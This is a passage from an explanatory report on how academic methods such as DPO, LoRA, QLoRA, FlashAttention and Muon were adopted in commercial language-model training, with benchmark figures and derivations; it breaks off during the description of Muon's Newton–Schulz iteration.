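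Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a chat test graded by GPT-4. Llama 2 Chat, ten times larger and trained with human feedback, scored 6.86. Xwin-LM, a model of Zephyr's size trained with PPO, scored 6.19, but its developers had published no details of its training, so the algorithm may not explain the gap. The 70-billion-parameter version of Xwin-LM beat Zephyr on another chat test, 95.6% to 90.6%. Tunstall and colleagues measured helpfulness but not safety. Still, they showed that a small team could produce a good chat model in an afternoon, and they released the code, data and model.

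The following month, the Allen Institute used DPO on Tülu 2, a 70-billion-parameter model that scored 7.89 on MT-Bench. The Stanford group had left open whether DPO would work at that size. By the end of 2023, a university had supplied the method, a company had supplied the settings, and a nonprofit had tested it at scale, so a large developer could adopt DPO without doing that work itself.

Mistral AI, the French company whose base model Zephyr was built on, soon used DPO too. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2024) reports that Mixtral Instruct was trained with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. The model scored 8.30 on MT-Bench, about level with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the paper calls it the best open-weight model as of December 2023. The paper gives no reason for choosing DPO. Mistral may have noticed Zephyr because it was built on a Mistral model, but that is only an inference.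 Mixtral Instruct was already on a public leaderboard on 22 December, so Mistral used DPO at least a little earlier than the eight-month lag suggests.

### Meta's reasons and changes

Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that it also tried PPO, but chose DPO because DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. The report contains no figures for this comparison.

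DPO replaced only the PPO step of the older procedure, however, and Meta kept its reward model. Meta ran post-training in six rounds and collected new human comparisons for each. In each round, it trained the reward model on all the comparisons so far, typically sampled 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and used the reward model to pick the best one as a demonstration for supervised fine-tuning. It then ran DPO, mainly on the newest comparisons, because the answers in them came from models similar to the one being trained.

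Meta also made two changes to the loss. First, it left out formatting tokens, such as the one that ends an answer. These tokens appear in both answers of a pair, so including them pushes their probability up and down at once, and Meta had seen models repeat their endings or stop abruptly. Second, it added a term, with a weight of 0.2, that directly rewards a high probability for the better answer. Meta used the same β as Zephyr, 0.1, but a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, twenty times higher, so the very low rate that made DPO usable for Zephyr is evidently not needed in every setup.

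Meta's first announcement of Llama 3, in April 2024, listed PPO alongside DPO, supervised fine-tuning and rejection sampling (the best-of-many selection described above). In May, Lambert guessed that Meta ran DPO and then PPO. In the July report, Meta mentions PPO only as something it explored. Either Meta changed its procedure or the announcement was loosely worded, and anyone counting the algorithms Meta used from the announcement alone would have included both.

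### A service for OpenAI's customers

On 17 December 2024, OpenAI (2024) added DPO to its fine-tuning service for GPT-4o, under the name Preference Fine-Tuning. It charged the same price per token as for supervised fine-tuning and recommended the method for subjective matters such as tone and style. Rogo AI, an early customer that makes an assistant for financial analysts, reported that scores on its own benchmark rose from 75% to over 80%. Also on 17 December, Microsoft (2024) announced the method for the OpenAI models it hosts.

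This is direct proof of adoption, but only in customer fine-tuning. OpenAI is now closing its whole fine-tuning platform, so the closure does not reflect a judgment about DPO in particular. According to OpenAI's guide *Direct preference optimization*, new users can no longer join, and eligible existing customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027.

The forum post *Direct Preference Optimization in One Minute* summarized the Stanford paper and announced a prediction market on whether a frontier lab would adopt the method before 1 January 2025. The terms of the market, Manifold's *Will DPO or an Explicitly DPO-based Technique be Used to Train…*, named OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Google, and also allowed techniques derived from DPO. At the last recorded price, traders put the chance of adoption at 84%, but the record doesn't show how the market resolved.

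Meta's April announcement led the market's creator to expect a "yes", but the creator had not yet decided whether Meta counted as a frontier lab. OpenAI's service arrived two weeks before the deadline, and it is unclear under the market's terms whether a customer's version of GPT-4o would count. The traders were right that DPO would spread, but it is hard to judge whether they were right about core training at the four named companies, because those companies reveal little about it.

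### The earlier method that did not catch on

DPO had a close competitor in SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback), which researchers at Google published earlier in May 2023. SLiC-HF can also train a model on pairs of answers without reinforcement learning. Its loss penalizes the model unless the better answer's log-probability exceeds the worse one's by a set margin, and a second term keeps the model close to its supervised fine-tuning. Lambert calls it the first modern method of this type. It didn't catch on, which Lambert attributes to "a combination of factors" without naming them, adding that it is always tricky to explain why research methods get adopted.

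The two papers appeared within weeks of each other, so timing can't have mattered much. Simplicity doesn't explain the choice of DPO either, since both methods avoid PPO and both losses take only a few lines of code. The derivation is a better candidate. It shows that DPO aims at the same goal as the established procedure, which gave engineers a reason to expect that it could replace PPO. Zephyr may also have helped by giving DPO a public recipe that worked, but that leaves open why Hugging Face chose DPO. Neither explanation has direct evidence behind it, such as testimony from people who considered both methods.

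Which method developers chose affects how much credit universities get. If developers had settled on SLiC-HF instead of DPO, any count of methods by origin would attribute training on preference pairs without reinforcement learning to Google, even though practice might have changed in much the same way.

### Head-to-head tests against PPO

Independent researchers later compared DPO and PPO under more equal conditions, and PPO usually came out slightly ahead. Lambert cites two 2024 studies, by Xu and colleagues and by Ivison and colleagues, which trained models with different algorithms on controlled data. A third, by Tajwar and colleagues, examined the role of answers generated during training. Lambert writes that DPO and its relatives were "a hair behind" in all three.

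Lambert described the design and preliminary results of the Ivison study. The team started from a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model, changed one part of the training at a time, and tested factuality, reasoning, coding, chat, safety and truthfulness. The steps went as follows:

- DPO on human comparisons published by Anthropic brought small gains in chat, safety and truthfulness.
- Replacing those comparisons with UltraFeedback brought larger gains.
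- Switching from DPO to PPO, still with UltraFeedback, improved more of the measures, most of all a chat benchmark called AlpacaEval 2.
- A larger reward model helped with difficult reasoning but made some other results worse.
- Adding more prompts to the PPO stage helped on some coding and reasoning tests, but inconsistently.

One of the takeaways was "PPO gets the best model, but we don't know why".

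Meta found the opposite, and there are at least three possible explanations. First, PPO is very expensive on a 405-billion-parameter model, so it could be slightly better than DPO per run but worse per dollar. Second, Meta collected new comparisons from its latest models in every round, which gave its version of DPO some of PPO's advantage, whereas the DPO runs in the Ivison study used fixed datasets. Third, PPO has more settings to tune, and poor tuning at Meta or in the original Stanford tests could have made DPO look better.

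My reading of the academic comparisons would be too generous to either side if it ignored the size of the gap.

The gap was small, and in the Ivison study better data also brought clear gains. Lambert concludes that the choice among DPO-like algorithms matters far less than the starting model and the data. A developer that can build good preference data quickly may therefore do better with DPO than one that spends the same time getting PPO to run.

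### When the better answer becomes less likely

One weakness of DPO is that its loss can stay the same even when the better answer becomes less likely. If the two log-ratios in the worked pair were −1 and −4 instead of +2 and −1, the difference would still be 3 and the loss would still be 0.554. But the better answer would be only 37% as likely as it was before training, and the worse one less than 2% as likely. When Z(x) cancelled in the derivation, the absolute level of the rewards cancelled too, so a pair of answers determines only the difference between them.

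This happens in practice. In his course lecture *Direct Preference Optimization*, Lambert points to a run with a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the gap between the answers widened while the better answer's probability could still drift down. The lost probability can go to answers that appear in none of the pairs. Some researchers suspect that this encourages behavior nobody trained for, though Lambert says the practical effect is not well known. Meta's extra term is one remedy, because it directly rewards the better answer's probability. Other remedies, such as Cal-DPO and AlphaPO, adjust the loss in different ways.

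Another response is to change the data. A fixed dataset contains answers from other models or earlier versions, so DPO can train the current model on text it would rarely write. In online DPO, the current model writes new answers during training and a judge compares them. A variant called D2PO uses a reward model to label the new pairs. Both methods keep DPO's simple loss but bring back text generation and a judge, which are much of what DPO was meant to avoid. Meta's six rounds of fresh comparisons are a less demanding compromise.

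Researchers disagree about how fresh the answers need to be. The Allen Institute's work on Tülu 3, in November 2024, suggested that some of them should come from the model in training. Later work at the institute, on an idea called Delta Learning, emphasized the difference in quality between the answers in each pair. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) describes an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that scored 76.0% on GSM, a test of school mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from a slightly weaker model lowered its score to 70.3%, and answers from a much weaker model lowered it to 46.4%. DPO on the same answers, with the slightly weaker model's marked as better and the much weaker model's as worse, raised it to 81.5%.

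The result also made preference data cheaper to produce. The Tülu 3 recipe used GPT-4o to judge answers from 22 models. Geng and Lambert's simpler recipe used two small models and marked the larger one's answer as better. The Olmo 3 team and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 team independently arrived at a similar setup in 2025, taking the better answers from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the worse ones from a model with 0.6 billion.

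### DPO beside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

DPO and PPO, as described so far, both depend on judgments about which answer is better. In mathematics and programming, software can often check whether an answer is correct. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses these checks instead of a reward model.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek published in 2024, is a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The model attempts each problem several times, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group average. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so the right ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, before rescaling. The group average replaces PPO's value function, so GRPO doesn't need a separate value network.

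RLVR weakened the case for DPO even in areas where no program can check the answer. Developers that train reasoning models have to build the software and skills for large-scale reinforcement learning anyway. Once they have them, applying reinforcement learning to preferences takes much less extra effort, so DPO's simplicity matters less. Lambert expects this investment to keep reinforcement learning ahead in preference training.

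DPO nevertheless remains in use, often as one stage among several. Lambert lists four examples from 2025:

- Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 used DPO on reasoning traces after supervised fine-tuning.
- Nvidia's Nemotron 3 combined it with a related method in a single stage, using data scored by a reward model.
- Liquid AI's LFM2 used a version that adjusts for the length of answers, followed by a final round of RLVR.

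These are mostly smaller developers, and none of the four models was among the most capable of its time. The 2026 reports on K2-Horizon and DeepSeek-V4 instead emphasize training specialist models and combining them. Lambert thinks DPO leads to a good model but not the best one, and that most labs have the engineers to do something better. He helped build Zephyr, Tülu and Olmo 3, all of which used DPO, so he is unlikely to be biased against it, but he views the largest companies' practices from outside.

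Geng and Lambert's account of Olmo 3 shows how much work remained even when the researchers and the adopting developer were at the same institute. An academic paper on preference training would normally cover none of this work. Models trained on the new preference pairs sometimes introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Some did better on tests for made-up facts but seemed to make up more in use, which the team traced to a bias in answer length. One supervised model scored lower than another but ended up far better after DPO, so picking the best model at each stage would have meant discarding it. At larger scale, the team also had to fix communication between chips and the way the software divided the model among them.

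The evidence about core training at closed companies is mostly testimony. Lambert writes that people in top labs got "immense benefit" from DPO and that leading models still use methods of this type extensively, but does not name the labs or models. In the lecture, Lambert asks why DPO seems to come up so rarely at the frontier. Both could be true if companies use DPO as a minor step that they don't bother to mention. OpenAI's fine-tuning service shows that the company had a working implementation by December 2024, but not whether it used DPO to train its own models. A closed developer could run a short DPO stage before reinforcement learning, as Liquid AI does, without outsiders being able to tell.

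## Low-rank adaptation and other ways to fine-tune few parameters

Fine-tuning all of a model's parameters takes several times as much memory as running the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of that extra memory use by freezing the existing parameters and training a small set of new ones. Microsoft researchers published LoRA in 2021, but university researchers did some of the work that made it practical.

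### Training under 1% of the numbers

Running a model requires its weights, which usually take two bytes each. Training it with Adam also requires, for each weight, a two-byte gradient that shows how to adjust the weight and two running averages of past gradients, which often take four bytes each. That makes 12 bytes per parameter, or 780 GB for a model with 65 billion parameters. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reports just over 780 GB for Meta's LLaMA 65B. Storing that much would take at least ten chips with 80 GB of memory each.

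Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, guessed that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model itself. Suppose W is one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns. Full fine-tuning can change every number in W. LoRA leaves W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

B is a d × r matrix and A is r × k, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. The constant α scales the change. A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is zero at first and training begins from the original model.

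A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B and A contain 65,536 each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78% of the original. Training requires gradients and running averages only for these 131,072 numbers. The product BA is still a full-size matrix, but each of its columns is a weighted sum of B's 16 columns, which restricts the changes LoRA can make.

Hu and colleagues reduced the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. The frozen weights take about 350 GB at two bytes each, so they account for nearly all of the remaining memory.

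LoRA saves less computation than memory. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, from September 2025, explains that full fine-tuning takes about three multiplications per weight for each token: one to calculate the output, one to pass the gradient back to earlier layers, and one to work out how to change the weight. LoRA skips the third for the frozen matrix, and the two thin matrices add little computation. In the 4,096 by 4,096 example, LoRA takes about 67% of the computation of full fine-tuning.

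### QLoRA

Dettmers and colleagues at the University of Washington reduced the memory that the frozen model takes up. Their method, QLoRA, stores each frozen weight in 4 bits instead of 16 and converts it back to 16 bits for calculations. Gradients pass through the frozen weights to the LoRA matrices, which stay at 16 bits.

Four bits allow only 16 values. Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve, so the Washington group placed the 16 values closer together near zero, where most weights lie. Each block of 64 weights also needs a scaling constant, which at 32 bits adds half a bit per weight. By compressing these constants too, the group cut the overhead to 0.127 bits per weight and saved about 3 GB on a 65-billion-parameter model. QLoRA can also move optimizer data into the computer's ordinary memory when the graphics chip briefly runs out of its own. Together, these changes allowed LLaMA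 65B to be fine-tuned on a single 48 GB chip.

Hu and colleagues had applied LoRA only to the attention matrices, and many others copied them. Dettmers and colleagues could not match full fine-tuning of LLaMA 7B that way. They had to apply LoRA to every linear layer in the network's blocks, while the choice of rank made little difference. The extra matrices added almost no memory, because a typical set of LoRA parameters for this model took 26 MB, compared with 5,048 MB for the compressed model.

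### An industrial method with academic relatives

Researchers had trained small additions to frozen language models before LoRA. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, nearly all of them at Google, inserted small trainable layers called adapters into the language model BERT in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019). Their method scored within 0.4% of full fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of language tests, while adding only 3.6% as many parameters per task. According to the survey *Adapter-based Approaches to Knowledge-enhanced Language Models* (2024), the design built on modules by Rebuffi and colleagues. Rebuffi's group had developed these modules for image recognition at the University of Oxford.

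Xiang Lisa Li and Percy Liang of Stanford published prefix tuning in 2021. It also leaves the model's weights unchanged, training only a sequence of vectors that the model processes as if they came before the user's text.

Hu and colleagues objected to both approaches on practical grounds. Adapter layers have to run in sequence with the rest of the network, which made GPT-2 medium 21–30% slower when processing one short input at a time, though only 2–3% slower on large batches. Prefix tuning was hard to optimize and used up some of the input length the model could handle. LoRA adds no delay, because an engineer can add BA to W once after training and then run the model as usual. Speed probably helped LoRA displace the other two, since companies that serve models to the public care a lot about response times.

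LoRA lists Microsoft as the employer of everyone who wrote it, though one of them also gave an email address at Carnegie Mellon University. It therefore reached Apple and most other adopters from another company, so it doesn't count as a method from academia or a nonprofit. Its popularity is good evidence that companies adopt each other's published work, but not that academia influences commercial models. The academic contribution is narrower and consists of the Oxford modules, prefix tuning (a baseline in the LoRA paper), QLoRA, and some of the software for running many adapters at once.

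### Many customers on one base model

A company that sells fine-tuning would struggle to keep a separate full-size model in memory for each customer. With LoRA, it can load one base model and store a small adapter for each one. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 customized versions of GPT-3 would take 354 GB this way, compared with 35 TB for 100 full copies.

Merging an adapter into the weights removes the delay, but the merged model serves only one customer. Punica, a 2023 system from the University of Washington and Duke University, handles requests for many adapters in one batch. It runs the shared weights on the whole batch and adds each customer's own BA separately. Thinking Machines notes that vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running models, now support this too.

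Thinking Machines sells LoRA training through a service that Kellogg (2025), in *ThinkyMachines*, identifies as Tinker. With other services, the name of the training method may not show which weights change. OpenAI's DPO service, for example, could in principle have adjusted all of GPT-4o's weights or only an adapter, because the DPO loss works with either.

### Apple's adapters

Apple has documented its use of LoRA in unusual detail. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2024) describes a model with about 3 billion parameters that runs on the user's device, with LoRA adapters for individual features. A rank-16 adapter takes up tens of megabytes, and the device swaps adapters in and out of memory as needed. The report appeared about three years after the LoRA paper, but that gap doesn't show how long frontier developers took to adopt the method, since Apple's own evaluations a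 year later put its server model behind GPT-4o.

Apple also used LoRA to recover quality lost when it compressed its on-device model to an average of 3.7 bits per weight. It trained a recovery adapter on about 10 billion tokens, or 0.15% of the original training, and used it as the starting point for each feature's adapter. Apple compared the setup to QLoRA but said that QLoRA is meant to save memory in training, while Apple wanted to switch quickly between features.

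Apple (2025) went further and compressed the on-device model to 2 bits per weight. Even with a recovery adapter, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 67.8 to 64.4. The server model, compressed to about 3.6 bits per weight, lost less than a point. For that model, Apple moved the most important components of each matrix into the adapter before compressing the rest. Apple cited a similar method by Meng and colleagues but didn't say whether it got the idea from them.

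The recovery adapters count as core training, because they are part of the models Apple ships to everyone. But they restored abilities the models already had. When Apple used reinforcement learning to improve the same models, it updated all the parameters.

In 2025, Apple also began letting app developers train their own rank-32 adapters. Each took up about 160 MB and worked with only one version of the base model, so developers had to retrain it after every model update. Apple has since dropped the program. Its *Foundation Models adapter training* page lists a final version of the toolkit that doesn't work with the 2026 operating systems, and a reply in the Apple developer forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* confirms that support has ended. Neither gives a reason. In its June 2026 announcement of new models built with Google, Apple mentions adapters only for image editing, so it's unclear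 whether its text features still use them.

### Tests against full fine-tuning

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Columbia University and the company Databricks, provides the best-known evidence of LoRA's limits. They trained Llama 2 7B in two ways. One resembled pre-training, with up to 20 billion tokens of raw code or mathematical web pages, and the other used much smaller sets of questions and answers. They tuned the learning rate separately for LoRA and full fine-tuning, and applied LoRA to all the main layers. The table compares the best score for full fine-tuning with the best score for LoRA at rank 256, the highest rank they tried.

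| Training data | Test | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens of code | HumanEval (programming) | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Up to 20 billion tokens of mathematical web pages | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers | HumanEval | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| 103 million tokens of mathematics questions and answers | GSM8K | 63.4% | 64.2% |

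LoRA kept up with full fine-tuning on the small datasets but fell behind on the large ones. In programming it needed a high rank to keep up, and after four passes through the data, rank 16 reached only 35.8% and rank 64 only 41.7%. Biderman and colleagues measured how full fine-tuning changed the weights and found that the changes had a rank 10 to 100 times higher than is typical for LoRA. The guess behind LoRA, that these changes have a low rank, was therefore wrong for these tasks, at least as a description of full fine-tuning.

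LoRA preserved more of the model's existing abilities. After training on the 20 billion tokens of code, the rank-256 LoRA model averaged 61.7% on three tests of common sense and science, while the fully fine-tuned model averaged 54.5%. The two methods differed little after training on mathematics. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning even when both fit the new task equally well, but more at very high learning rates.

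John Schulman, who had led the work on PPO at OpenAI, and colleagues at Thinking Machines then studied when LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models at ranks from 1 to 512 and tried a range of learning rates for each setup. High-rank LoRA matched full fine-tuning on instruction and reasoning datasets of ordinary post-training size, as long as it was applied to all the layers. Applying it only to the attention matrices gave worse results, even with as many trainable parameters. LoRA also did worse than full fine-tuning in some tests with large batches, and a higher rank didn't help.

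They attribute the failures to limited capacity. Earlier research suggests that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and a typical training text contains at most about 1 bit of new information per token. A rank-256 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 0.7 billion parameters, enough for roughly 1.4 billion bits. On this estimate, the 20 billion tokens of code in the Columbia experiment could exceed the adapter's capacity, while the 73 million tokens of programming answers would fit easily. But capacity can't fully explain the results, because rank 64 should also have had ample room for the programming answers, and it still scored eight points lower than rank 256.

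Thinking Machines had a commercial interest in a favorable result, since it launched its LoRA service the same week. Later tests mostly support the result, with a small penalty for LoRA. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning in 72 matched settings across nine Qwen and Llama models. LoRA never beat full fine-tuning, but it typically achieved 98% of the improvement. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), a small Qwen model trained with LoRA reached the same goal as with full fine-tuning using slightly less computation but 13–56% more training steps. That comparison used only one run per setting.

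Many weaker results for LoRA may come from poor tuning. Thinking Machines found that LoRA worked best with a learning rate about 10 times higher than full fine-tuning needs, and *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* puts the typical ratio closer to 33. Reusing the learning rate from full fine-tuning will therefore make LoRA look bad. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), the first comparison of the two methods on classifying unsafe prompts was inconclusive. After the researchers chose a better learning rate for each method, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, averaged over 15 runs each. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the Columbia results, however, because that team also searched for good learning rates.

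### Reinforcement learning with tiny adapters

LoRA has done surprisingly well in reinforcement learning. When Thinking Machines trained Llama 3.1 8B on math problems and rewarded correct answers, even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. This is probably because the model learns only whether each answer was right, which is about one bit of information per attempt. With 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each, it could learn at most about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for this model has 3 million parameters.

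Other experiments had similar results. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes a study of PPO on LLaMA 7B in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning. In *SRPO* (2026), a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest with about a third of the memory. The contest has only 30 problems, so the gap is roughly half a problem. Smaller changes to the weights may also do less damage. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), LoRA moved the weights only about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning and left the model's input and output layers unchanged.

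Makers of open training tools responded quickly. *LoRA Without Regret*, a Hugging Face guide, explains how to reproduce the Thinking Machines results with Hugging Face's library, and kalomaze's *RL Learning with LoRA* describes the addition of LoRA to prime-rl, an open framework for reinforcement learning. None of this work documents a frontier developer using LoRA in its own reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines predicted that LoRA could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model trained on 5.3 million attempts, but that prediction is not evidence of how DeepSeek trained the model.

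### Customization and pre-training

LoRA loses most of its advantages in pre-training. Pre-training starts from random weights, so there is no useful model to freeze, and it produces one model for everyone, so there aren't many copies to store. A run like K2-Horizon's, with 15.1 trillion tokens, also contains more information than the whole network could store by the 2-bits-per-parameter estimate, so freezing 99% of the network would waste most of the capacity that the developer is paying for. Developers usually pre-train with large batches to keep thousands of chips busy, and LoRA sometimes performs poorly with large batches. Researchers have still tried low-rank methods in pre-training, and *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* includes initial pre-training among LoRA's uses. But the Columbia results suggest that LoRA would reduce quality even when a developer continues training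 from a finished model.

Customers usually need to store much less information. Apple advised app developers to collect 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and at least 5,000 for a complex one. If each example had 500 tokens, 5,000 of them would contain at most about 2.5 million bits. One of Apple's 160 MB adapters would have about 80 million parameters at 16 bits each, which could store 160 million bits by the same estimate.

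## Attention software, optimizers and architecture changes disclosed in reports and released weights

LoRA is little used in pre-training, but several other methods from universities and independent researchers have become part of it. A developer's own report, code or weights can often show whether a technique went into a released model, which press accounts rarely do. Some methods leave no trace in the finished model, so the evidence for them is weaker.

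The table lists five cases.

| Method | Where it came from | First published | Earliest known disclosure by a frontier developer | Lag (months) | Visible in the released model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | Stanford | May 2022 | Meta, LLaMA, February 2023 | 9 | No |
| YaRN | Nous Research, EleutherAI and the University of Geneva | September 2023 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 8 | Yes |
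| Attention sinks | MIT and Meta, with others | September 2023 | OpenAI, gpt-oss, August 2025 | 23 | Yes |
| Muon | Keller Jordan and collaborators | December 2024 | Moonshot AI, Moonlight, February 2025 | 2 | No |
| Gated DeltaNet | MIT and Nvidia | December 2024 | Alibaba, Qwen3-Next, September 2025 | 9 | Yes |

### FlashAttention

Attention is the calculation that determines how much each token draws on the others. For every token, the network produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares each query with each key to get a score, converts each row of scores into weights that sum to one (the softmax function), and uses the weights to average the values. Leaving out a scaling factor, the steps are

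S = QKᵀ, P = softmax(S), O = PV

With N tokens, S and P are N × N matrices. At 8,192 tokens, S has 67 million entries per attention head, which take up 134 MB at two bytes each. A layer usually runs dozens of heads in parallel, and with 64 heads, S alone would take up 8.6 GB.

Standard software wrote these matrices to the graphics chip's main memory and then read them back. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) argued in *FlashAttention* that this traffic, rather than the arithmetic, made attention slow. An Nvidia A100 has 40 to 80 GB of main memory, which can transfer at most about 2 TB per second. The small memories beside its 108 processors are roughly ten times faster but hold only 192 KB each, or about 21 MB in total. That is less than a sixth of the space needed for one head's scores at 8,192 tokens.

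FlashAttention therefore never stores the whole matrix of scores. It loads a block of keys and values into fast memory, calculates their scores against a block of queries, adds the result to a running output, and discards the scores. Softmax divides each score's exponential by the sum of the exponentials across the row, which the program can't compute until it has processed every block. Dao and colleagues solved this by keeping two numbers per row: the largest score so far, m, and the running sum of e^(score − m).

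Suppose the first block of a row contains the scores 1 and 3. Then the maximum, m, is 3 and the sum is e⁻² + 1 = 1.135. If the next block contains 4 and 2, m rises to 4. The program multiplies the old sum by e⁻¹ to correct for the new maximum, then adds 1 + e⁻² to get 1.553, the same sum it would get from all four scores at once. It corrects the running output similarly, so the final answer is exact apart from rounding.

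Training also requires a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights and normally needs S and P again. FlashAttention recalculates them block by block instead of storing them, which takes more arithmetic but less time. In a test with a medium-sized GPT-2 model and 1,024 tokens, operations rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion, memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 GB, and running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

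Whole training runs sped up less, because attention is only part of the computation. Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 up to three times faster than widely used software did. They trained BERT-large, an older language model, 15% faster than the record on a standard industry benchmark. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) puts the typical speedup over ordinary attention code at two to three times.

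Before FlashAttention, researchers had proposed many versions of attention meant to be faster, but most of them approximated the result. Dao and colleagues noted that many of these weren't faster in practice and that developers hadn't widely adopted them. Some did run faster than FlashAttention on texts longer than about 1,000 tokens, so speed alone doesn't explain why developers adopted FlashAttention instead. A developer that switches to an approximation risks a worse model and may find out only after an expensive training run. FlashAttention carries hardly any such risk because it computes attention exactly.

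The idea of avoiding the full matrix wasn't new either. Markus Rabe and Charles Staats of Google had published a memory-saving method of this type in December 2021. The first disclosed use combined academic and corporate work. Meta reported that LLaMA, one of the five models whose innovations Barnett catalogued, used an implementation inspired by the Google paper, with the backward pass from FlashAttention.

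OpenAI disclosed its own use of FlashAttention in August 2025, 39 months after the paper, when it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company used FlashAttention to save memory and speed up training. OpenAI may have used such software earlier, since it had published few details of this kind in the meantime. The larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million H100-hours to train, so a 15% speedup would have saved about 300,000 chip-hours.

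Readers can't check OpenAI's statement against the weights and have to rely on the company's word. FlashAttention performs the same calculation as ordinary attention, so a model trained with it has no distinguishing features.

According to the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI also wrote parts of the training software in Triton, a programming language for graphics chips that Philippe Tillet and two colleagues published in 2019, when Tillet was at Harvard. Tillet later joined OpenAI, brought Triton with him, and is among the contributors to gpt-oss.

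Such software can contribute only a limited amount. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay whose author disclaims expertise in training language models, points out that no program can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity. A threefold speedup is therefore a one-time gain on given hardware. But hardware keeps changing, and engineers have to redo much of the work for each new generation. *Not All Attention Is Equal* describes one such revision, FlashAttention-2, which divided the work better among a chip's processors.

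### Ray, vLLM and SGLang

Three systems with roots at the University of California, Berkeley have also entered training, and their use can't be detected from the finished weights either. Ray, from 2017, spreads a program over many machines. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has said publicly that the company used Ray to train its largest models, without specifying which parts of training ran on it.

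Engineers wrote vLLM and SGLang to run finished models for users. While generating text, a model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache. Programs used to reserve one continuous block of memory for each conversation, and much of it went unused. vLLM instead stores the cache in small pages, which *Advancing Transformer Architecture in Long-Context Large Language Models* (2023) describes as a response to this waste.

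Reinforcement learning turned vLLM and SGLang into training software, because the model has to generate many answers to be scored. DeepSeek describes using vLLM for this step in the version of its R1 report published in *Nature* in 2025. The Chinese company Z.ai used SGLang for the same purpose when training GLM-4.5. Both uses count as core training, although neither program was originally a training method.

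### How Muon works

The Muon optimizer came out of the Modded NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small GPT-style model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible. Participants share the code for their records. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *Muon* that the optimizer improved the speed record for matching the smallest GPT-2 by a factor of 1.35 and cut the record for an image-recognition task from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one A100. The group included independent researchers and people at MIT, and OpenAI soon hired Jordan.

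Jordan published the main write-up of Muon as a blog post on 8 December 2024. Record runs were already using Muon, so the two-month lag in the table slightly understates the time since it became public. Jordan has little faith in optimizer papers, and the blogger varunneal quotes Jordan as writing, "I only trust speedruns". Competitors have a strong incentive to tune the method that holds the record, so a new optimizer has to beat a good baseline. Beating that baseline gives a company a better reason to try a method than a comparison against settings its inventors chose, but the contest uses small models.

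Adam adjusts every number in a weight matrix separately. Muon treats the matrix as a whole. At each training step, it first adds the new gradient, G, to a decaying sum of earlier ones:

M_t = μM_(t−1) + G_t

Any matrix M can be written as UΣVᵀ. This splits it into a set of independent directions, with the strength of each (its singular value) on the diagonal of Σ. A few directions are often much stronger than the rest, so an ordinary update would mostly change the weights along those few. Muon sets all the strengths to about one, which leaves UVᵀ, and then takes a step of size η:

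W_(t+1) = W_t − ηUVᵀ

For a square matrix, UVᵀ is the orthogonal matrix closest to M. Rakhuba (2025) uses this fact to explain the method in *Matrix Optimization and Muon*. The weaker directions may hold information about rarer patterns in the data, and equalizing the strengths lets the model learn from them sooner. This explanation of why Muon works is plausible but not established.

Calculating U and V exactly at every step would take too long, so Muon approximates the result with a procedure called Newton–Schulz iteration. It scales M so that no singular value exceeds one, calls the result X, and repeats the following update five times:

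X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

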